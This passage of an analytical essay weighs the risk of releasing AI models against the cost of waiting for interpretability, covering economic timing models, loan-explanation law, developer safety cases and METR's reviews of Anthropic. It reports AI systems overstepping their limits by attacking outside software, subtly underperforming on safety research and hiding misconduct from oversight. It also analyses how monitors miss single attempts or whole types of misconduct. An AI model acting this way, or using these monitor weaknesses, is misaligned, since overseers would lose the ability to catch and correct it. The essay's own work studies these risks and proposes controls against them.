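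To supply the concepts, the company built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text using more than 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computation, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

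This is encouraging evidence that interpretability need not make a language model much worse. But the sum explains only the last step, not how the layers below concluded that an applicant's debt was heavy, and "everything else" could contain whatever the labels missed. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that train the unlabelled part not to carry information about the labelled concepts. That would keep information about religion out of the unlabelled part, but not a harmful plan that nobody had thought to label. Steerling-8B is also far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, so the results are little evidence of whether the approach would work for the most capable agents.

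### When understanding falls behind

The progressive view depends on understanding keeping pace with what models can do and how widely people use them. Some improvement is not enough, as a simple calculation shows:

missed faults = number of runs × fault rate × (1 − share of faults caught)

Suppose a developer's checks catch 60% of serious faults, and a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs. In a million runs, the developer will miss 40 of 100 faults. If better tools raise the share caught to 80% while use grows to 10 million runs, the developer will miss 200 of 1,000. To keep the number missed at 40, it would have to catch 96%. Each missed fault may also do more harm if a newer model has more autonomy.

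A developer needs a way to tell whether its understanding of its models is falling behind. One measure is the share of serious incidents whose cause investigators can establish and confirm by experiment. This is more informative than the number of reported incidents, which may be low only because faults are hidden. If the share falls from one generation of models to the next, understanding is falling behind, even if the tools have improved. The Hugging Face attack would count as a partial failure, since METR had an explanation but could not test it.

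Before each release, developers could also record which serious faults they expect and how often, then compare this forecast with what happens in use. An increase in serious surprises would be a warning.

By one measure, understanding has already declined, because GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although its actions are easier to monitor. A developer that followed the progressive view would therefore give Astra narrower uses than its predecessor wherever safety depended on reading the model's reasoning, until the developer had another way to check that Astra was safe.

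## Weighing the risk of deploying against the cost of waiting

Waiting gives researchers time to make a model safer, but people go without its benefits in the meantime. A simple rule compares the two. Suppose that releasing a model today has a chance *p*₀ of causing a severe failure, and that *t* years of further research would lower this chance to *p*ₜ. If the failure would cost *L*, and users would forgo benefits worth *B* each year, waiting pays when:

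(*p*₀ − *p*ₜ) × *L* > *B* × *t*

Two invented cases illustrate the rule. Let one year's benefit be the unit, so that *B* = 1, and suppose a year of research would cut the risk of failure from 2% to 1%. Waiting that year forgoes a benefit of 1. If a failure would cause a loss equal to 200 years of benefits, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the developer should wait. If the loss would be only 20, which is below the break-even point of 100, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.2, so the developer should release the model.

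Each further year of waiting must also save at least as much as the delay loses. If a second year cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it would save 0.005 × 200 = 1, which exactly equals the loss from the delay. If the risk starts at 2%, even eliminating it in a year would save only 0.02 × *L*, so a one-year wait can't be worthwhile unless *L* is above 50. For the bank's loan model, *L* is probably below 50, because the bank can reopen a wrong refusal.

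### What the rule leaves out

Waiting costs more if the present situation is harmful. Suppose the bank's current model wrongly refuses applicants, which costs 1.5 a year, and its replacement would not. Then even if *L* is 200, waiting a year would save 2 but cost 2.5.

A model can also do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the protection that an extra month of research gives to later development with the danger during that month.

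Some risks fall only when people use the model and expose its faults. Suppose three-quarters of the drop in risk from 2% to 1% would come this way. Waiting without users would then save 0.0025 × 200 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which may irreversibly spread a dangerous technology, from learning by waiting, which delays its benefits. One kind of learning can't always replace the other, because some side effects appear only after a technology has been widely used for a while. In their model, a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can spread and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

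If another company would release an equally useful and equally dangerous model anyway, one developer's delay removes little risk, and users lose little because they can switch. The developer bears most of the loss. If the rival's model is more dangerous, the delay may even increase the risk by sending users to it. An agreement among developers to wait together would avoid these problems, but it may become harder to keep over time. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but after 24 months of compliance it needs less than six.

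The rule also ignores who bears the losses and who gets the benefits. A developer that would pay for only a tenth of the damage treats a loss of 200 as a loss of 20. In the invented cases, that is enough for it to release a model that society would want held back.

### Slower adoption when damage may be permanent

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study this gap between private and social costs. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its capability, and some of them cannot switch back.

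For the main case, in which the damage outweighs the benefits, a sector should adopt the technology when:

extra output per year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1%. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. A sector should therefore adopt the technology only if being unable to stop would cost less than 200 times the extra output it gains in one year, since 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 200. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and the limit rises to roughly 475 times one year's extra output.

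Adoption in this example should be very slow. The new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its potential for damage grows along with its capability, and because a short delay gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result can reverse where the damage is smaller than the benefits.

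Companies that pay for only part of the damage a new technology causes adopt it too early. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors, because the most harmful uses can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or temporarily barring it from the sectors where it could do the most damage. By that reasoning, companies could use a language model to summarise loan applications long before they used one to manage a power grid.

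The model is less informative about explainability, because it assumes that waiting reveals the danger but does not reduce it. It also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this second assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. Their figure of 40 to 60 years is therefore not an argument against the view that developers learn by deploying.

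### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

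Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and puts it at about 6 in the United States. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is therefore 0.06 and the right side 0.10, so people should use the AI. The value of a year of life rises as they grow richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2%, the left side would start at 0.12, so they should never begin.

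How long people should keep using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling however much people consume, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

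Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

The case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medicine than on productivity. Longer lives directly offset the risk of death, while even unlimited wealth would add little to well-being, which is already near its ceiling.

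Jones calls the yearly extinction risks "completely made up" and doesn't claim to settle whether to stop. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider extinction worse. The models leave out safety research, so they can help assess whether to take the risk, but not whether the odds would be better next year. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option to pause. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code that had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

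### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

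Research can lower the risk, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The bracket comes to about 1.07, and the best wait is eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations, including these:

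| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying deployment for a long time makes sense only when the risk is high and explainability research is progressing at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, the results aren't worth waiting for. A long delay is also unnecessary when progress is very fast, because most of the research will soon be done.

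Applying the waiting rule to these assumptions shows why Bostrom's model favors launching soon. A year's wait gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and missing 1,400 years of life. That is an average loss of 35 years, or 34 after counting the year they live while waiting. A failed launch would also lose them 1,400 years, so reducing the risk of failure from 2% to 1% would save 14 years on average, which is too little to justify the wait.

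Other assumptions can change the answer. With an initial risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of that risk a year, the best choice under the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore often favours developing it quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This reasoning applies well to interpretability, since researchers need a trained model before they can examine its activations. But he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered if the first pause came too early, and AI could advance abruptly after a pause if hardware and algorithms had kept improving during it.

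In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation ignores future generations. This is the most important criticism, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would do them little harm. Counting them raises *L* far more than *B*. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of annihilation in exchange for a very long life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

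Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations for later work, and he says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not argue that counting only people now alive is the correct perspective. Haggstrom regards that restriction as a way of avoiding responsibility for reckless conclusions. The calculation may be sound, but it can guide a government only if that government cares solely about people now alive.

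Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason than others to want an early launch. Binder's earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If the people who decide on a launch think mainly of themselves, they may take a larger risk than humanity should.

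### What researchers have measured

These models concern systems far more capable than today's, and their inputs are mostly assumptions. There is some evidence on the benefits and harms of current systems, but it doesn't give a reliable value for *B* or *L*.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is a poor guide to current models' abilities, but it is still a good reason not to estimate *B* by asking users. Newer agents have outperformed experienced researchers at fixing known alignment problems, but a developer could get much of that benefit by using the model internally, without releasing it.

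The harm from a delay can also exceed the benefits lost in the first year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. If AI follows the same path, releasing a model a year late may lose little at first but could delay every later gain that depends on it.

The documented harms from agents are serious but limited so far. Claude Mythos 5's PyPI attack shows that severe misbehaviour can reach real systems, but it does not show how often that would happen in ordinary use or how much harm an irreversible failure would cause.

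The evidence is weakest on how much a year of interpretability research would improve safety. None of the three economic and philosophical models or the auditing experiments measured how much such research lowers the chance of a severe failure. The experiments measured detection rates, which allow only a rough illustration. A verbalizer raised the share of audits that found a planted motive from under 3% to as much as 15%. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of a dangerous hidden motive, that a year of research raises detection from 3% to 15%, and that the developer successfully repairs every fault it finds. The remaining risk would then fall from about 1.94% to 1.70%. With *B* = 1, that 0.24-point reduction justifies a year's wait only if *L* is above about 417.

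A larger improvement in detection would make waiting much more attractive. If a year of research raised detection from 15% to 60%, the risk would fall by 0.9 percentage points and the break-even loss would drop to about 111. But these estimates assume that auditors find real faults as often as planted ones.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives much larger reductions in risk for safety research in general. In one scenario, a laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research early in an 18-month period of rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, measured at the average for the period, and no new capability is delayed. Gan says the probabilities come from judgements about risk and are not estimates. The scenario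 illustrates how a developer can improve safety by giving up something other than time, in this case services to customers.

### The values that decide the answer

Under the waiting rule, the decision depends mostly on how large the loss from a failure (*L*) would be compared with a year's benefits (*B*), and on how much risk a year of research removes. If *L* is 20 times *B*, the risk has to fall by more than 5 percentage points a year for waiting to be worthwhile. If *L* is 1,000 times *B*, a fall of just over 0.1 percentage points is enough. People who agree about the state of interpretability can therefore still disagree about a release because only one of them counts future generations.

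*L* depends most on whether people can undo a failure. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if every sector could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old one. Restricting what a model can access offers some of the same protection. If this reliably reduced *L* from 200 to 20 in the invented case, the developer would no longer need to wait.

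A high *L* doesn't justify waiting if interpretability research makes no progress. If waiting won't lower the risk, the choice is between releasing the model now and never releasing it, which is the question Jones asks. A developer that pauses for interpretability research should therefore repeat its auditing games every few months. If its auditors get no better at finding planted faults, it has little reason to expect much from another year of the same research.

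## Setting conditions for release

Data-protection law in the European Union already entitles an applicant who is refused a loan to an explanation, so the bank cannot wait for interpretability to improve before giving one. The model's developer has separate duties, which concern catastrophic risks rather than individual decisions.

### Explaining a refused loan

The leading European ruling concerns an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

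A language model's own account of its reasons would not reliably meet that standard, as the loan experiments showed. But the court also suggested telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which a bank can measure with paired applications. Suppose the bank reruns a refused application, and the model refuses it in 18 of 20 runs as written and in 6 of 20 runs without the mention of religion. The refusal rate falls by 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12 points, √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

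The court held that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. By the same reasoning, a bank could not satisfy an applicant with a file of weights or an attribution graph. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

The bank may still have these duties even if an employee signs off each refusal. They apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the court interpreted that phrase broadly in 2023, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

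The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems of this type, including Article 13, to December 2, 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, but that article relies on the postponed rules for classifying systems, so it is unclear how much it will help credit applicants before then.

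In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

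A bank could meet all these duties without examining a model's activations. The hard part is knowing which factors to test, because an application written in prose contains far more of them than a form with ten boxes. Sparse autoencoders or verbalizers could suggest some factors, but the bank would avoid the problem if it used a short set of rules to make the decision, as Rudin recommends.

### What developers must do before a release

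The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to release their most capable models only if they judge the severe risks acceptable, and to justify that judgement to the EU's AI Office. The code lists transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, and staged access as another possible measure, but it does not require either for every model.

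California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The law does not require them to explain how a model works inside, and it does not give the state power to approve or refuse a release.

The companies' own frameworks mostly tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before launching a model that reaches certain capability levels. The company extended this to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.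 Google DeepMind also accepts automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a safeguard against deception, until the model can reason effectively in ways a monitor cannot follow. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that developers may not be able to rely on this safeguard for long.

None of these laws and frameworks requires developers to have interpretability findings before releasing a model, but developers can use such findings as evidence.

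Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become less binding in one important respect. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin objects that the policy's third version abandons commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also points out that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, since nobody knows yet which tests will matter for the next model. But a company under competitive pressure can also use flexibility to release a model it would once have held back, so outsiders need to be able to examine its reasons.

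### How a safety case works

A developer can explain why it considers a system safe enough in a safety case, which divides that conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In 2025, Anthropic practised making such a case for the models it had deployed at the time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of those models taking autonomous actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

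In its August 2026 report, Anthropic makes a much longer argument, covering Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without being noticed. Several other claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic had not seen severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models and treated this as evidence that there was none, but that evidence would be weak if a model could hide its misconduct well.

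Another part of the argument concerns harm that people can reverse. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would try something harmful more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors were looking, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. If a monitor has a chance *d* of catching each attempt independently, then:

P(at least one of *n* attempts caught) = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

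If *d* were only 30%, the monitor would still catch at least one of 20 attempts 99.9% of the time. But a model that made a single attempt would escape 70% of the time, so a safety case for irreversible harm cannot rely on the model making repeated attempts. The 99.9% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor cannot detect a whole type of misconduct, the chance of catching that type can never exceed 90%, however many attempts the model makes. Anthropic has seen such a blind spot in monitors that accepted Mythos 5's belief that its surroundings were simulated.

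Internal evidence would help most with the claim about covert capabilities, because hidden planning is what text monitors are most likely to miss. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), says a negative result "tells us little", so the safety case should also report how often the same tools found planted faults of this kind.

A safety case also goes out of date. When Anthropic published its August report, ten days after the UK AI Security Institute disclosed Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, a gap Anthropic did not notice at the time. An argument that relies on a safeguard should therefore include evidence that the safeguard was running.

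### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, in agreement with the report, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

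The reviewers were much more critical of the argument itself. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company has since promised to evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all its conclusions.

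METR had reached a similar split verdict in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

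A developer can reasonably release a model that nobody understands if the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but this justification stops applying as models improve. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". If a later model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the developer will need good evidence about its alignment or its safeguards, and METR found that evidence to be the weakest part of the August report.

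It also matters whether the reviewer can require the developer to do anything. Amodei has promised embedded evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, depends on Anthropic's permission for access, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The October review is evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but no evaluator has the power to stop a release under the arrangement Amodei describes.

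Readers may also be unable to check a reviewer's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government regulator could see such evidence without publishing it, much as a European court can examine the trade secrets behind a credit score.

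### Conditions for three uses

The conditions proposed here are analysis, not existing law. They depend on how much harm a use could do, whether people could undo it, and how much the model does without approval:

| Use | Who could be harmed | Whether people can undo the harm | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | Applicants, one at a time or as a group | Mostly, by reopening the application | Possible for every refusal |
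| Coding agent | The user, and anyone whose systems the agent can reach | Usually inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment), often not outside it | Practical only for risky steps |
| AI doing AI research | Potentially everyone affected by later models | Difficult once later models have inherited a fault | Practical only for major decisions |

For a loan decision, the applicant needs a faithful reason, and the bank needs evidence that the model treats similar applicants alike. The bank can already get both by running paired applications through the model repeatedly. It should run these tests before the model affects any customer, and again after every change to the model or its instructions, since either change can introduce a new bias.

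If changing a protected characteristic such as religion reverses decisions in repeated runs, the bank should stop using the model's recommendations and reopen the refusals that the characteristic may have affected. If staff cannot establish the reasons for some class of refusals, such as those that depend on a long written explanation of irregular income, the bank should narrow the model's role. The model could still extract figures from those applications while a person made the decision. Banning language models from lending until researchers can explain their circuits would therefore make their use depend on the wrong evidence.

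The developer of a coding agent needs to know what leads the agent to exceed its instructions and whether its monitors would detect this. For long tasks, logs of the agent's actions and written reasoning provide much of this information, and probes may catch some cheating that the logs omit. The developer does not need an explanation for every line of code, since tests and reviewers can check the code itself.

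The first condition should be that the sandbox works, which the developer has to test directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, including the PyPI attack, in which Claude had internet access by mistake. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of them because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A developer can evidently search its records at this scale, but it would be better to find an open connection by testing the network before the agent runs.

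Fixing the sandbox is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents the company had reported by then to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In all these cases, as in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, the models ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. The rate of nine bad runs in 43 is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary customers would see such runs, but it shows what the safeguards have to prevent.

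Staged release can then widen access as evidence accumulates, though the evidence from one stage supports the next less than it might seem to. Since *n* clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, the number of failures to allow for in a next stage of *m* runs is up to:

expected failures ≤ 3 × *m*/*n*

After 3,000 clean runs, expanding to 30,000 could still cause about 30 serious failures. This is acceptable if each failure means restoring a deleted folder from a backup, but not if it means malicious code on strangers' computers. The developer should therefore expand quickly only where it can reverse the damage. Publishing code, using credentials and contacting outside systems should require human approval for much longer.

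After one confirmed attack by the agent on an outside system, the developer should withdraw network access and unsupervised use from that version. It could restore them after reproducing the behaviour, finding its cause, and showing that the repair still worked when it replayed the case with the details changed. Even without an attack, the developer should narrow access if its monitors catch a smaller share of planted misconduct than they did when it set the current limits. That share could fall if a successor writes out less of its reasoning, even if its behaviour looks better.

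When AI is used for AI research, the greatest danger is that a model weakens the safety research or monitoring that people rely on to judge its successors. A model could do this by subtly underperforming, which leaves no forbidden action for a monitor to catch. The developer therefore needs assurance about the model's motives as well as its results, and current methods are worst at providing assurance about motives.

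Limited capability is also becoming a less reliable reason for confidence. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

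METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

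A condition on public release would come too late for this use, because developers put new models to work on internal research before releasing them. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing a single model at release. It tried the idea in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviews on a fixed schedule would also cover models like the unreleased one in Anthropic's August report.

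Before a model works on safety research without close supervision, the developer should give the model problems to which the developer knows the answers and look for signs that it is holding back. The model's activations may help reveal this, as they did when Claude 3.5 Haiku withheld answers to easy questions. Other researchers, or a model from a different family, should also repeat a random sample of the work. If a model sabotaged ten projects and staff repeated 5% of all projects, they would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Repeating 25% would raise the chance to 94% but would be expensive, and staff would still have to recognise the sabotage.

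If a model knowingly withholds effort on safety research, even once, the developer should take it off that research, because its earlier results would be in doubt. If a model is proven to have tampered with another model's training data, tests or monitoring, the developer should end its unsupervised use throughout the company. The developer should also stop using any model it helped train until people have checked its work on that model. If evaluators can no longer show that a model is too weak to do serious damage, the developer should restrict it to work that people can verify, unless the developer has measured evidence that its monitors and audits would catch sabotage.
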